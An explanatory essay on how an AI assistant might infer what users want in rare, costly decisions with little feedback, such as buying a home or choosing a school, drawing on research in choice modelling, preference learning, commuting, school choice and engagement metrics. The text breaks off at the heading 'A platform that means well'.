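# Inferring what users want in rare, high-stakes decisions with little feedback

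## What makes these decisions different?

A woman asks an AI assistant to help her choose a home. She says that a short commute matters most to her, but in the evenings she looks at listings for large houses far from her office and returns to some of them several times. To give useful advice, the assistant has to work out what she wants, and what she says conflicts with what she browses. It won't find out soon, if ever, whether it got this right, because she will probably buy only one home this decade and will never live in the ones she turned down.

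Parents choosing a school and patients choosing between treatments are in much the same position. Economists, psychologists and medical researchers studied such decisions long before software could advise on them. Computer scientists have since begun studying them too, partly because many people now ask AI assistants for personal guidance.

### Three senses of "what she wants"

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person does. The buyer's evening browsing is evidence of one, as an offer on a house would be. A listings site would count the same browsing as engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as clicks and time spent. A *stated preference* is one that a person reports in words, ratings or answers to hypothetical choices, as the buyer did when she mentioned the commute. Her *considered preference* is what she would choose if she were well informed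 and had reflected on it. Nobody observes this preference directly, and it may match her remark, her browsing or neither. For example, after trying the commute at rush hour and carefully reviewing her budget, she might choose an average house at a moderate distance, which she has never mentioned or clicked on.

Economists have usually treated revealed preferences as the ones that count. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) accept this for a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but not for a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate such shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so her purchase reflects some mixture of what she wants and what she has misunderstood. Beshears and colleagues call the preferences that represent a person's actual interests "normative preferences".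 These are close to considered preferences, but a person could be well informed, think hard and still choose against her interests.

Authors disagree about which of these an assistant should serve. Many favour the considered preference, but somebody has to estimate it, and an adviser who claims to know what the buyer would want if she thought harder can use that claim to justify overruling her. Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman argued that governments are unlikely to work out people's preferences and choose well for them, and Beshears and colleagues agree with them to a surprising degree. If the only alternatives were government paternalism and consumer autonomy, they would take autonomy "without hesitation". They recommend that a government act more like a doctor, whose patient is free to ignore the advice, and that it advise only where the various measures of people's interests tend to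 coincide.

If the assistant followed that rule with the home buyer, it would say nothing just where she wanted help. But it is not obvious that the rule applies to her, because unlike a worker whose employer sets a default, she came looking for advice.

### Rare and costly, with one branch unseen

Her choice differs in four ways from most choices that software makes recommendations for. First, it is rare. Weiss (2026), in *Average homebuyers are 40, NAR says. Here's advice from Long Island pros*, reports that American homeowners are staying put longer and that first-time buyers are older than ever. Once (2026), in *First-time buyer share inches up as cash purchases hit record*, gives their median age as 40, citing the National Association of Realtors' latest survey. Someone who buys her first home at 40 and stays in it will not make this choice often enough to get good at it.

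A mortgage is also among the biggest financial decisions an American consumer makes (Barr, Mullainathan and Shafir, 2008, *Behaviorally Informed Home Mortgage Credit Regulation*), and a bad one can be ruinous. *Enabling Good Housing Decisions* (Hussain, 2009) describes a McDonald's worker in Maryland who earned $35,000 a year and borrowed $500,000 in 2005 to buy a house.

Hussain's larger point is that buying a home fixes many other things in place, which makes the purchase hard to reverse. A large loan makes it harder for the buyer to leave her job. A couple who buy together can no longer separate without serious repercussions. Choosing the number of bedrooms involves a guess about children, and in the United States, where school funding depends on local property taxes, the address largely determines which school they attend. Hussain thinks these values differ so much that nobody can sensibly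 weigh them against each other, or say what a better school is worth in monthly payments. That seems too strong, since people make this trade every time they buy a home. But the claim may be partly right, and if so, the buyer has no settled, considered preference on some of these questions for an assistant to infer.

She will also learn what it is like to live in the house she bought, but not what it would have been like to live in the one she rejected.

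By contrast, a viewer who picks a bad film for the evening loses two hours at most. She can stop after twenty minutes, and the film she passed over will still be there tomorrow. The streaming service records that she stopped, and by the end of the year it may have a hundred such records. If it guesses wrong about whether she likes westerns, the mistake does little harm and is soon corrected.

The film viewer gets *corrective feedback*, which is information that shows whether a choice was a mistake in time to improve a later one. The home buyer learns plenty after she moves in, such as how long the drive takes in November and which rooms she never uses, but hardly any of this is corrective. To know whether she chose wrongly, she would have to know how life in the other house would have gone. Even then, her next purchase may be ten years away, when she has a different job and perhaps a family.

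### When people need help choosing

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein favour steering people gently while leaving every option open. They argue that people are most likely to need such help when the benefits and drawbacks of a choice come at different times, when the problem is difficult, when it comes up rarely and when feedback is poor. To illustrate poor feedback, they describe a golfer who could practise putting all day without improving because she never sees where the ball ends up. Most families, on the other hand, manage their milk supply very well without any mathematics because they buy milk every week.

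Fifth, they add that people choose badly when they cannot translate the options into the experiences that will follow. A diner has this problem with a menu in a language she cannot read, as does a saver choosing between a "capital appreciation" fund and a "dynamic dividend" fund. A home buyer can read every line of a listing, but "four bedrooms, 55 minutes from the centre" gives her little sense of what an ordinary evening in that house would be like. Her preference between two listings may therefore be a poor guide to which home she would prefer to live in.

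Thaler and Sunstein find little evidence that people perform better as the stakes rise, although an economist might expect the extra care people take to make up for their lack of practice. They also observe that the decisions that matter most tend to be the ones people have practiced least.

Competition between sellers doesn't reliably protect buyers either. Thaler and Sunstein imagine an extended phone warranty that costs $20 and pays out $2 on average. It can survive in a competitive market because no firm makes money by talking people out of buying it. Barr and colleagues describe the same problem in mortgages. Borrowers facing many complicated loans may focus on the most salient number, often the lowest monthly payment. Lenders then compete on that number, and people choose loans they would find inferior on further reflection. Brokers in the American market of 2008 could also earn more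 by placing borrowers who qualified for cheaper loans in more expensive ones. Inferring those borrowers' preferences from the loans they signed would wrongly suggest that they liked expensive credit.

### Good feedback and misleading feedback

Poor feedback can be worse than none. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished two kinds of learning environment, an idea that Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) develop in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the right action or judgement. In a *wicked* one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Their example is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid fever early. He felt patients' tongues with his hands and predicted typhoid. He was invariably right because he was carrying the disease from one patient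 to the next, so more experience only made him more confident.

Hogarth and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where she applies what she has learned. They call the environment kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random noise, and wicked if there are systematic mismatches. For example, a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the low scorers would have done, so his experience lacks part of what he needs to know. If he also gives his recruits excellent mentors, they will do well partly because of the mentoring, and the test will look better than it is.

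Like the manager, the home buyer has experience only with the options she chose, in her case the places she has lived. What she knows about commuting may also be out of date, if most of it comes from a rented flat and an earlier job. And she may be subject to the "hot stove" effect, in which a bad early experience makes people avoid an option and so never discover that they were wrong about it. One miserable year on a crowded train could lead her to rule out every distant suburb, including some with quiet trains where she would get a seat. That year might also be why she says a short commute matters most.

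An assistant can inherit the same gaps. Hogarth and colleagues note that larger samples may not help when the mismatch is systematic. A million records of past purchases could show how well long commutes suited the people who accepted them, which is different from how well one would suit her.

They suggest building kind environments on purpose. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, participants watched simulated outcomes of a random process one after another, then judged the probabilities quite accurately on problems that people typically get wrong. A buyer could sample a hundred simulated mornings of traffic in the same way. She would get a better idea of how often she would be late for work, but not of how much she would mind.

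### When choices depart from considered preferences

Limited personal experience is one of five conditions under which Beshears and colleagues expect people's choices to diverge from their interests. Their evidence shows how much people rely on repetition to make even ordinary decisions well. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as those with at least four years' experience. Each time a holder pays a fee, she becomes a third less likely to pay it again the next month. A middle-aged worker has no comparable way of learning whether she is saving enough for retirement. She could learn from others, but people respond far more to their own experience. The collapse of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing wiped out their employees' retirement accounts, which were heavily invested in company shares, but workers at other American firms did little to reduce their holdings in their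 own employers.

For cases like the credit card, Beshears and colleagues recommend giving more weight to what people do after long experience than to what they do at first. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't help with the home buyer, because she will buy too few houses to gain that experience.

Passive choice is another of the conditions. At four companies, 25 to 43 per cent of workers were in the retirement plan six months after being hired when they had to opt in, compared with 86 to 96 per cent when they were enrolled unless they opted out. The enrolment method can hardly have changed the workers' interests. Buying a house involves more active choice, but a buyer may well accept a website's default search radius or the first loan a bank offers.

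Complexity and marketing apply to her more clearly. Worker participation in retirement plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds offered. Fees differ by a factor of ten among funds that track the same American share index. Service quality does not explain the difference, so Beshears and colleagues attribute part of it to marketing.

The last condition, choice over time, has a small piece of mathematics behind it. Suppose that a person gives full weight to what happens now and multiplies everything later by a factor β (beta) of one half, with no further discounting. An investment costs her 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units one period afterwards. For the home buyer, this might be a test drive from a distant house to her office at eight in the morning. If she considers it some days ahead, both amounts lie in the future, and the drive looks worth making:

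−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

On the morning itself the effort is immediate and only the benefit is halved:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

A woman who plans a drive and then stays at home has made two contradictory choices, one in her plan and one in her action. Beshears and colleagues conclude that revealed preference cannot be a reliable guide here, and that deciding between the two requires a further assumption about what is good for her.

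Nearly all of their evidence comes from saving and investing. Extending it to houses, schools and treatments is an inference, though a fairly safe one when it comes to limited experience. A home buyer is, if anything, worse off in that respect than a saver, who can at least change her contribution next month.

### Why assistants may come early to these markets

The conditions that make these decisions hard also make people want help with them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents, software that acts on a person's behalf, to gain ground first in markets where people already hire human agents. In these markets the stakes are high, there are many possible counterparties, comparing options takes work, and one side often has far more experience than the other. Their example of unequal experience is home buying, which the buyer does about once a decade and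 the professional does daily. They suggest that an AI agent drawing on millions of transactions could give every user the negotiating power of someone who makes such deals all the time.

That is plausible for negotiation. It is less clearly true of advice on what to buy, because sales records include the price and date but usually not whether the buyer was happy with the purchase three years later.

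Shahidi and colleagues note this difficulty when they compare sellers with buyers. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent needs to learn only how she trades one against the other. A buyer may care about dozens of things, including location, commute, schools, safety, the house's size, layout, age and style, its price, and its resale value. With that many dimensions, small errors in what she reports can propagate. They expect the number of dimensions to be a key predictor of whether people adopt agents. This is slightly at odds with their forecast of early success in real estate, though that forecast may fit sellers better than buyers.

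Shahidi and colleagues trace failures to two sources. The buyer may be unable to state her preferences fully or consistently, and the agent may misread what she does state. More careful *elicitation*, or finding out preferences by asking questions or offering test choices, could reduce both. They also imagine a home-buying assistant that notices a client repeatedly liking houses with large windows near parks, infers an unspoken wish for greenery and light, and raises it with her to reflect on. For the buyer who asked for a short commute, the same method would reveal her liking for large houses far from work. The assistant would then have to ask whether she wants to live in one or just likes looking at them.

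## How much does a person's behaviour reveal?

This week the home buyer opened ten listings, seven for large houses far from her office and three for smaller homes close to it. To infer her preferences from these clicks, an assistant needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how preferences, beliefs and errors produce behaviour. In the usual model, people tend to pick what they value more but sometimes make mistakes, which become rarer as the gap in value grows.

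### The standard choice model

Put exactly, the probability that she picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its value to her:

P(option) ∝ e^(α × value)

The number e is about 2.718. The parameter α (alpha) sets how closely her choices follow her values. If α is zero, she picks at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always picking the best option. Economists estimate demand with versions of this formula, which they call logit models. Computer scientists call a person whose choices fit the formula *noisily rational*.

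Suppose α is 1 and the assistant considers only two hypotheses, that the commute comes first for her or that space does, which it initially treats as equally likely. A nearby home is worth one unit more to her than a large one if the commute comes first, and one unit less if space does. Shown one of each, she would open the nearby home 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, a ratio of e to 1. So if she opens the nearby home once, the probability that the commute comes first rises from 50% to 73%.

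Each further choice multiplies the odds by e in one direction or the other, so opposite choices cancel. Seven of her ten choices were large houses, which leaves a net four in favour of space and makes the odds e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. The assistant would now be 98% sure that she puts space first, whatever she said about commuting.

Such high confidence from ten clicks depends on the value of α and on treating the clicks as independent. With α at 0.1 instead of 1, the same clicks would give only 60%. Nobody observes α directly, and it may be low for a tired person looking at houses in bed. If she opened seven large houses because the site showed her seven in a row, those clicks are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

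### When more data make the answer worse

Random errors average out over many choices, but systematic errors do not. Suppose the buyer really does care most about her commute, and listings make large houses look better than they are, because a photograph can show a wide kitchen but not the traffic. If this adds two units to the appeal of any large house while she is browsing, a nearby home that is worth one unit more to her will look one unit worse, and she will open the large house's listing 73% of the time.

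An assistant that ignores the effect of the photographs will count each of those clicks as evidence for space. After a hundred clicks in the expected proportion, it will favour the wrong answer by odds of about a hundred billion billion to one. It can't detect the error from her clicks, because an unbiased buyer who puts space first would also open the large house 73% of the time.

An assistant that accounted for the photographs would reach the opposite conclusion from the original ten clicks. If she wanted space and the photographs also drew her to large houses, she would open a nearby home only 5% of the time. Each of her three clicks on a nearby home therefore favours the commute by nearly six to one, while each click on a large house favours space by only 1.3 to one. Multiplying these ratios gives a 97% probability that the commute comes first. So the same clicks can support 98% confidence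 that space comes first or 97% confidence that the commute does, depending on an assumption about the photographs that the assistant cannot test from the clicks.

Statisticians call a model with this kind of fault *misspecified*. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Products that learn from clicks have the same problem when people use them impulsively. An assistant's success at predicting which listing the home buyer will open next is therefore poor evidence that it has correctly inferred which house she wants.

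### Any behaviour fits any set of wants

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a very powerful assistant cannot work out both a person's preferences and her biases from her behaviour alone. The paper models a person as two parts. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what she wants. A *planner* turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all her skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the resulting *policy*, meaning what she does in each situation. The proof assumes that the observer already knows her whole policy perfectly, so watching her for longer would not help.

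Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. So a buyer who opens seven listings for large houses might want a large house, a small house or no house at all, depending on what kind of irrationality the observer assumes.

Preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't help the observer rule out such an absurd planner, though it is enough in many other problems of learning from data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of the buyer must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and several absurd ones contain hardly anything else, so they are about as short as an explanation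 can be. For instance, she might want nothing and behave as she does by reflex. She might want, at every moment, exactly what she happens to do, which would make her perfectly rational. Or she might want the reverse of everything she does and be perfectly bad at getting it.

They also show that every sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length. A woman who loves gardens and chooses sensibly behaves just like a woman who hates gardens and reliably picks what she hates. A programmer can turn one description into the other by adding two minus signs, one to the wants and one to the planner. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to work out whether she likes gardens.

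The remaining step is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and their support for this is qualitative. A full account of a real person has to give the size of every bias in every setting. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the shift seems to have been larger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include that difference. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change their mind about it after hearing a good argument.

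Which explanation is shortest depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. But the designer would have to know the sensible explanation already.

In the worst case, the theorem matters a great deal in practice. Using an earlier result about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever an assistant does, there is some set of wants under which its losses are at least half as large as the worst possible. Yet people read one another's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. They hope that, given a few such assumptions, the rest could be learned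 from data. This seems the right reading, since the result rules out learning preferences with no assumptions but does not show that modest ones would fail.

For the home buyer, "photographs flatter large houses" is such an assumption, and somebody has to supply it. Listening to her does not entirely remove the need for assumptions, because talking is also behaviour. The assistant must assume something about how people's words relate to their wants before it can learn from her remark about the commute.

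### Building the errors into the model

Evans and colleagues study a case where the programmer does supply the assumptions. Their simulated person walks around a small grid of streets looking for lunch, and can go wrong in two ways. She may have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop is open. She may also discount delayed rewards, dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience.

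This formula produces reversals, as does the β rule behind the buyer's abandoned test drive. With k at 1 and delay measured in days, she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. On the thirtieth day, the $110 is still a day away and worth only $55 to her, so she takes the $100.

A *naive* person doesn't foresee such reversals, while a *sophisticated* one does. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in when she gets close. Beth, who is sophisticated, has similar tastes but takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts.

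The algorithm works backwards from a person's path to what could have caused it. It calculates how likely the path would be under many combinations of wants, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random noise, and weights each combination accordingly. From Alice's path it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist them. If the noodle shop turns out to be closed, Beth's path could also mean that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

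In the most interesting case, the walker goes to lunch three times, ending up at the doughnut shop twice and reaching the café once by a longer route. A simple count of visits favours doughnuts, as does a model without impatience, which has to treat the detour as noise. The full model, which includes impatience, gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. Someone who wanted doughnuts would have little reason to take the detour, so it is stronger evidence than either visit to the doughnut shop.

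Evans and colleagues then showed the same three lunches to 50 people, and 54% of them also thought the walker preferred the café. They take this as support for their model, but the support is limited because the margin of error is seven points either way, which includes an even split. The result does count against the idea that people assume someone most values whatever she chooses most often. In a separate experiment, 120 participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the walker's path, though they had already seen two earlier lunches that suggested she liked the café.

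Suppose the home buyer set her email alerts to exclude any house more than 30 minutes from work, and then went looking for such houses at eleven at night. The filter would be better evidence of what she wants than many clicks, because she would have little reason to set it unless she wanted to keep herself away from those houses.

The method's weakness is that it can only find errors that its designers thought of. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers having an algorithm learn the biases as well, because people may err in ways that nobody has listed. It grants that if all the biases were known, using them would "certainly be the superior choice". One attempt to learn them, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person. By their own theorem, though,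 what the algorithm infers depends partly on the choice of starting point, because data alone cannot settle it.

Evans and colleagues also had no independent record of what anyone wanted. They compared their model's inferences with the guesses of human judges, and they say that finding a better standard is a priority for further work. Human judges may be reliable enough about choices of lunch, where everyone has experience of temptation, but it is less clear that they are reliable about choices of house.

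### Small choices and large ones

Even a good model of the buyer's clicks might not apply to her purchase. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant an immediate reward and a delayed one, and the same distinction applies to houses. Nearly all the reward of opening a listing is the immediate pleasure of looking at a handsome house for a minute, while nearly all the reward of buying a house comes later. A model trained on her clicks therefore learns mostly what she enjoys looking at.

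She can also click on the large house without accepting the drive or the mortgage that comes with it, so her clicks may show that she likes space but not how many minutes a day she would give up for a fourth bedroom. Only a choice that makes her give up time for space, or space for time, can show that. Some everyday choices are closer to the trade she faces now. For example, if she regularly takes a crowded early train to be home by six, she is giving up comfort for time.

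The value of α may also differ if people take more care when they buy a house than when they browse. But care mainly reduces random error and can leave systematic error in place, so purchases, like clicks, can be misleading evidence of what people want.

### What home purchases show

Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, studied about four million American home sales and found that a swimming pool added more to the price when the contract date fell in summer than in winter, even though a pool bought in either season lasts through both. They attributed the difference to *projection bias*, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble today's. An assistant that learned from July sales would therefore infer that buyers value pools more highly than one that learned from January sales would. However, people who shop in summer may differ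 from those who shop in winter, and may go on to swim more.

Commuting bears more directly on the woman's decision. In economic theory, people accept a long commute only if something makes up for the time, such as a cheaper or better home or a better-paid job. If people choose well and markets work, those with long journeys should therefore be just as satisfied with life as everyone else. In *Stress That Doesn't Pay*, Stutzer and Frey (2008) tested this with a German survey that returned to the same people repeatedly, using 39,141 responses from 19,088 workers between 1985 and 2003. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

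The prediction failed. The quarter of workers with the shortest commutes, ten minutes or less each way, reported average satisfaction of 7.23 points, while the quarter with the longest, over half an hour, reported 6.99. Restless people might both commute further and report lower satisfaction, so Stutzer and Frey also compared the same people at times when their commutes differed. Commuting an hour each way was associated with satisfaction 0.20 points lower than having no commute. They deliberately did not adjust for income, because higher pay is one way people might be compensated for a long commute.

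For comparison, becoming unemployed was associated with a drop of about 0.67 points. Stutzer and Frey also estimated that a worker with the average commute of 22 minutes each way would need another €470 a month, 35% of average earnings, to be as satisfied as someone with no commute. They advise readers to treat that figure with caution, which is justified because the figure depends on a shaky estimate of how much extra income raises satisfaction.

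These figures do not show that home buyers choose badly, because a commute can also lengthen when the firm moves or traffic gets worse, and moving house is expensive. So Stutzer and Frey looked separately at 5,560 people who had changed home or job and so had a chance to choose again. Among them, an hour's commute was associated with a drop of 0.115 points, about half as much as before but still too large to be chance. Among those who had changed only their home, the group most like the woman in the example, the estimated drop was 0.19, but with only 2,316 people the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

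Stutzer and Frey favour the explanation that people overestimate how well they will get used to commuting. They also mention a study by the economist Uri Simonsohn, which found that people who moved between American cities chose longer commutes if they came from cities with long ones. If the same is true of the buyer, the commute she accepts may partly reflect where she lived before. But Stutzer and Frey admit that a cost they had not measured might explain their result, even if the commuters made no mistake.

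Other researchers have not always found this loss. Dickerson, Hole and Munford (2014), in *The relationship between well-being and commuting revisited*, tried a range of statistical methods and found no evidence that longer commutes generally go with lower well-being. The two main kinds of model they compared gave similar results, so the choice between them is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Kühne (2025), in *Take It Easy!*, used the German survey from 2003 to 2021 to study cases where an employer moved, changing employees' commutes without their choosing it. Longer commutes reduced satisfaction about two and a half times as much for employees without flexible working hours as for those with them.

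Because the employees did not choose the change, Kühne's design is better at isolating how a commute affects people, but it cannot show whether they choose commutes badly. The main lesson for an assistant is that the effects vary widely around the average. Whether 55 minutes would wear this buyer down may depend on whether she can start work at ten, which her clicks don't show.

### What school choices show

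School choice provides cleaner evidence, because researchers could give some parents information and not others. Low-income families in the public schools of Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, seemed to care less than others about academic results. Hastings and Weinstein (2007), in *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, set out two explanations. These parents might rationally expect their children to gain less from a strong school, or they might care just as much but find it harder to act on that concern.

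It was certainly hard to act on. Parents could choose among about 120 elementary schools. The district's guide was about 100 pages long and contained each school's description of its own good points, but no test scores. The scores were on a website, which showed them one school at a time. When parents asked the district's staff which school was best, the staff said it depended on the child.

In 2004 a federal law required the district to write again to families at schools that had missed their targets. Parents who had already chosen that spring received a new form, along with a plain three-page table of test results for every school. The share choosing a different school rose by five percentage points, from a base of 11%. Those who responded picked schools whose average scores were higher than those of their earlier choices by half a standard deviation of student scores, or about one standard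 deviation of school averages. The letter also gave these families a second chance to leave a school that had missed its targets, so the table may not explain the whole change.

Two years later, Hastings and Weinstein ran their own experiment, sending families at randomly selected schools a one-page list of schools sorted by test results. The list raised the share of parents choosing a school other than the guaranteed one by 6.6 percentage points among those who had not already received the federal table. It made no significant difference among those who had, which suggests that having the scores when choosing mattered more than the layout.

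Hastings and Weinstein also report results from a logit model fitted to these choices. Among families who had not received the federal table, the estimated preference for test scores doubled with the one-page list, which effectively closed the gap between low- and high-income families. The model had probably been counting parents' lack of information as a lack of interest, since a list is unlikely to have doubled how much they wanted their children to learn. An assistant that inferred what these parents wanted from their earlier choices would have underestimated how much they cared about test scores and recommended weaker schools.

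The better-informed choices also seem to have helped the children. Attending a school whose average score was one standard deviation higher raised a child's own score by an estimated 0.37 to 0.63 standard deviations after a year, though these estimates are only marginally significant.

A school can have high test scores just because it admits strong students, so a better measure of its quality is *value added*, the difference that attending the school makes to a student's results. *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) compared the ranked lists that New York City families submit with estimates of each high school's effect on its students. Families preferred schools with high-achieving students, but among schools with similar students, they showed no preference for the more effective ones.

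Those lists fit two different kinds of parent. One wants high-achieving classmates for her child and has found them. The other wants an effective school but can't see which schools are effective, so she uses the classmates' achievement as a sign. Both parents submit the same ranked list, so collecting more lists won't distinguish them.

To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what parents believe. Ainsworth, Dehejia and colleagues (2023) did this in *Why Do Households Leave School Value Added on the Table?*, which studies Romania, where the admissions system makes preferences unusually easy to observe. Families rank as many high-school tracks as they like. A computer goes through the students in order of their marks and assigns each one to the highest-ranked track on her list that still has room. A family gains nothing by misstating its preferences, and researchers can see every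 track the student could have entered.

On average, families could have chosen tracks with one standard deviation more value added, which would raise a student's chance of passing the school-leaving exam by 12 percentage points. In the working-paper version, Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) report that parents' ratings of the schools in their town explained only 17% of the variation in value added, but 33% of the variation in selectivity. Families came much closer to getting the most selective school they could than to getting the most effective one.

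Ainsworth and colleagues then gave parents at randomly chosen middle schools a ranking of local high schools by value added. On average, this moved students to tracks with only 0.05 standard deviations more value added. Nearly all the effect came from weaker students who had missed their top two choices. They gained 0.2 standard deviations, or 2.5 percentage points on their chance of passing. The ranking did not change parents' opinions of the two schools they already liked best.

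Next they estimated a choice model that used each family's beliefs about the schools instead of the researchers' measurements. This separated the effects of ignorance and taste. If every family had known the schools' true value added, the gap would have shrunk by at most a quarter. Most of the rest came from preferences for particular subjects and for high-achieving classmates.

The two school studies therefore differ on how much better information changes families' choices. In North Carolina, a page of facts doubled the apparent strength of a preference. In Romania, even perfect knowledge would have left most of the gap in place. This may be partly because the Romanian families already knew more about the things they cared about most. A high-school track also commits a teenager to a subject such as mathematics, humanities or agriculture, so parents probably consider the subject as well as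 exam results.

### Mistakes, or wants that nobody measured?

Much of this evidence compares people's choices with a measure that the researchers picked, such as exam results or satisfaction with life. When people's choices do poorly on that measure, they may have made a mistake, or they may have wanted something else. The Romanian families could have chosen schools with more value added, but many of them got something they preferred instead. Even in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, where information made such a difference, a large fraction of parents did not change their choice after seeing the scores. Some of them may have wanted a school near home. Hastings and Weinstein acknowledge that the district's staff may have been right that the best school depends on the child.

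The same defence applies to commuting. Stutzer and Frey found no sign that one partner's long commute makes the other partner happier, but they did not measure whether it makes the children happier. A mother who moved out of the city for a garden and a good school might report slightly lower satisfaction with her own life and still, on reflection, choose the same house again. Her purchase would then match her considered preference, and an assistant would be wrong to steer her towards a flat near the office.

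However, anyone can use this defence to justify any choice, by supposing that it served a hidden want. Taken to its limit, the defence becomes one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, in which a person always wants to do exactly what she does. A claim about an unmeasured want is therefore useful only if it predicts something. For example, we should expect parents who picked a weak school because they didn't know its scores to change their minds when they see them, but not parents who picked it because it teaches agriculture.

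Giving people information therefore helps distinguish mistaken beliefs from different tastes, but imperfectly. Some people will ignore or distrust the information, and it may change what people want as well as what they know. *Information, Preferences, and Household Demand for School Value Added* (Ainsworth, Dehejia and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the Romanian study, found that for families with weaker students the ranking seemed to have shifted preferences as well as beliefs, perhaps because families took a list sorted by value added as a sign that value added is what matters. People can also make mistakes with full information, as Alice did even though she knew exactly where the doughnut shop was.

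An assistant could run a small version of this test with the home buyer by showing the door-to-door travel time at eight in the morning beside the photographs of each house. If she stops opening the distant ones, she probably had not realised how far away they were. If she keeps opening them, she has some other reason for doing so.

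## Why do clicks and time spent mislead?

A listings site can count the houses a home buyer looks at, but it can't measure whether she is glad she visited. Suppose she looked at 11 houses per visit last month and 14 per visit this month, after a redesign. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a model in which this increase can mean that she now gets a quarter as much out of each visit. The designers would probably conclude that they had improved the site for her.

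### Two selves on one website

Kleinberg and colleagues start with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied it may want the host to refill it or take it away, and the host can't tell which from the bowl. They represent this conflict by dividing a user into a forward-looking self and an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen. The forward-looking self decides whether to visit at all, allowing for the time the impulsive self is likely to waste. They treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

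Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item, such as a listing, to the forward-looking self.
- W is the value of whatever she would otherwise have done with that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested in more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one.

At first she is interested. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. Once her interest runs out she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases together gives:

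expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula comes out negative, the forward-looking self stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. Her interest then lasts 10 listings and brings her 5 units of utility, but her impulsive self reduces that utility.

| Impulsive pull (p) | Listings viewed | Her utility |
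|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Designers who keep raising p will see visits get steadily longer until the user abruptly stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, sessions are longest exactly when her utility reaches zero.

The designers can't detect the problem from session length, because real improvements also lengthen visits. If p stays at 0.5 and better listings raise q from 0.9 to about 0.923, she also looks at 14 listings, but her utility rises from 4 to 5.5.

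A listing can be both tempting and useful, so impulsive pull isn't always bad. Suppose more tempting listings are also more valuable, so v equals 1.5 + p. The buyer then does best when p is about 0.68 and she looks at 12 listings. A site that maximised session length would push p to about 0.93, where she looks at 24 listings and gains nothing.

Long visits can be a bad sign even when nobody is tempted. In an earlier version of their paper, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a video on how to pair wireless earphones with a phone. One good video answers the question quickly, while a series of poor ones takes longer. Similarly, an AI assistant that needs twenty messages to explain a mortgage fee would look more engaging than one that explains it well in two. However, Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible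 when nothing on a site is very tempting and everything is about equally valuable.

Housing sites may not fit that exception. In the model, a user will tolerate a session up to v/W times as long as her interest lasts. That limit is 15 listings in the example, and it doubles to 30 if v doubles to 3. A woman who has to find a home by September gets a lot of value from listings, so a site could waste a great deal of her time before she gave up on it.

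### A platform that means well

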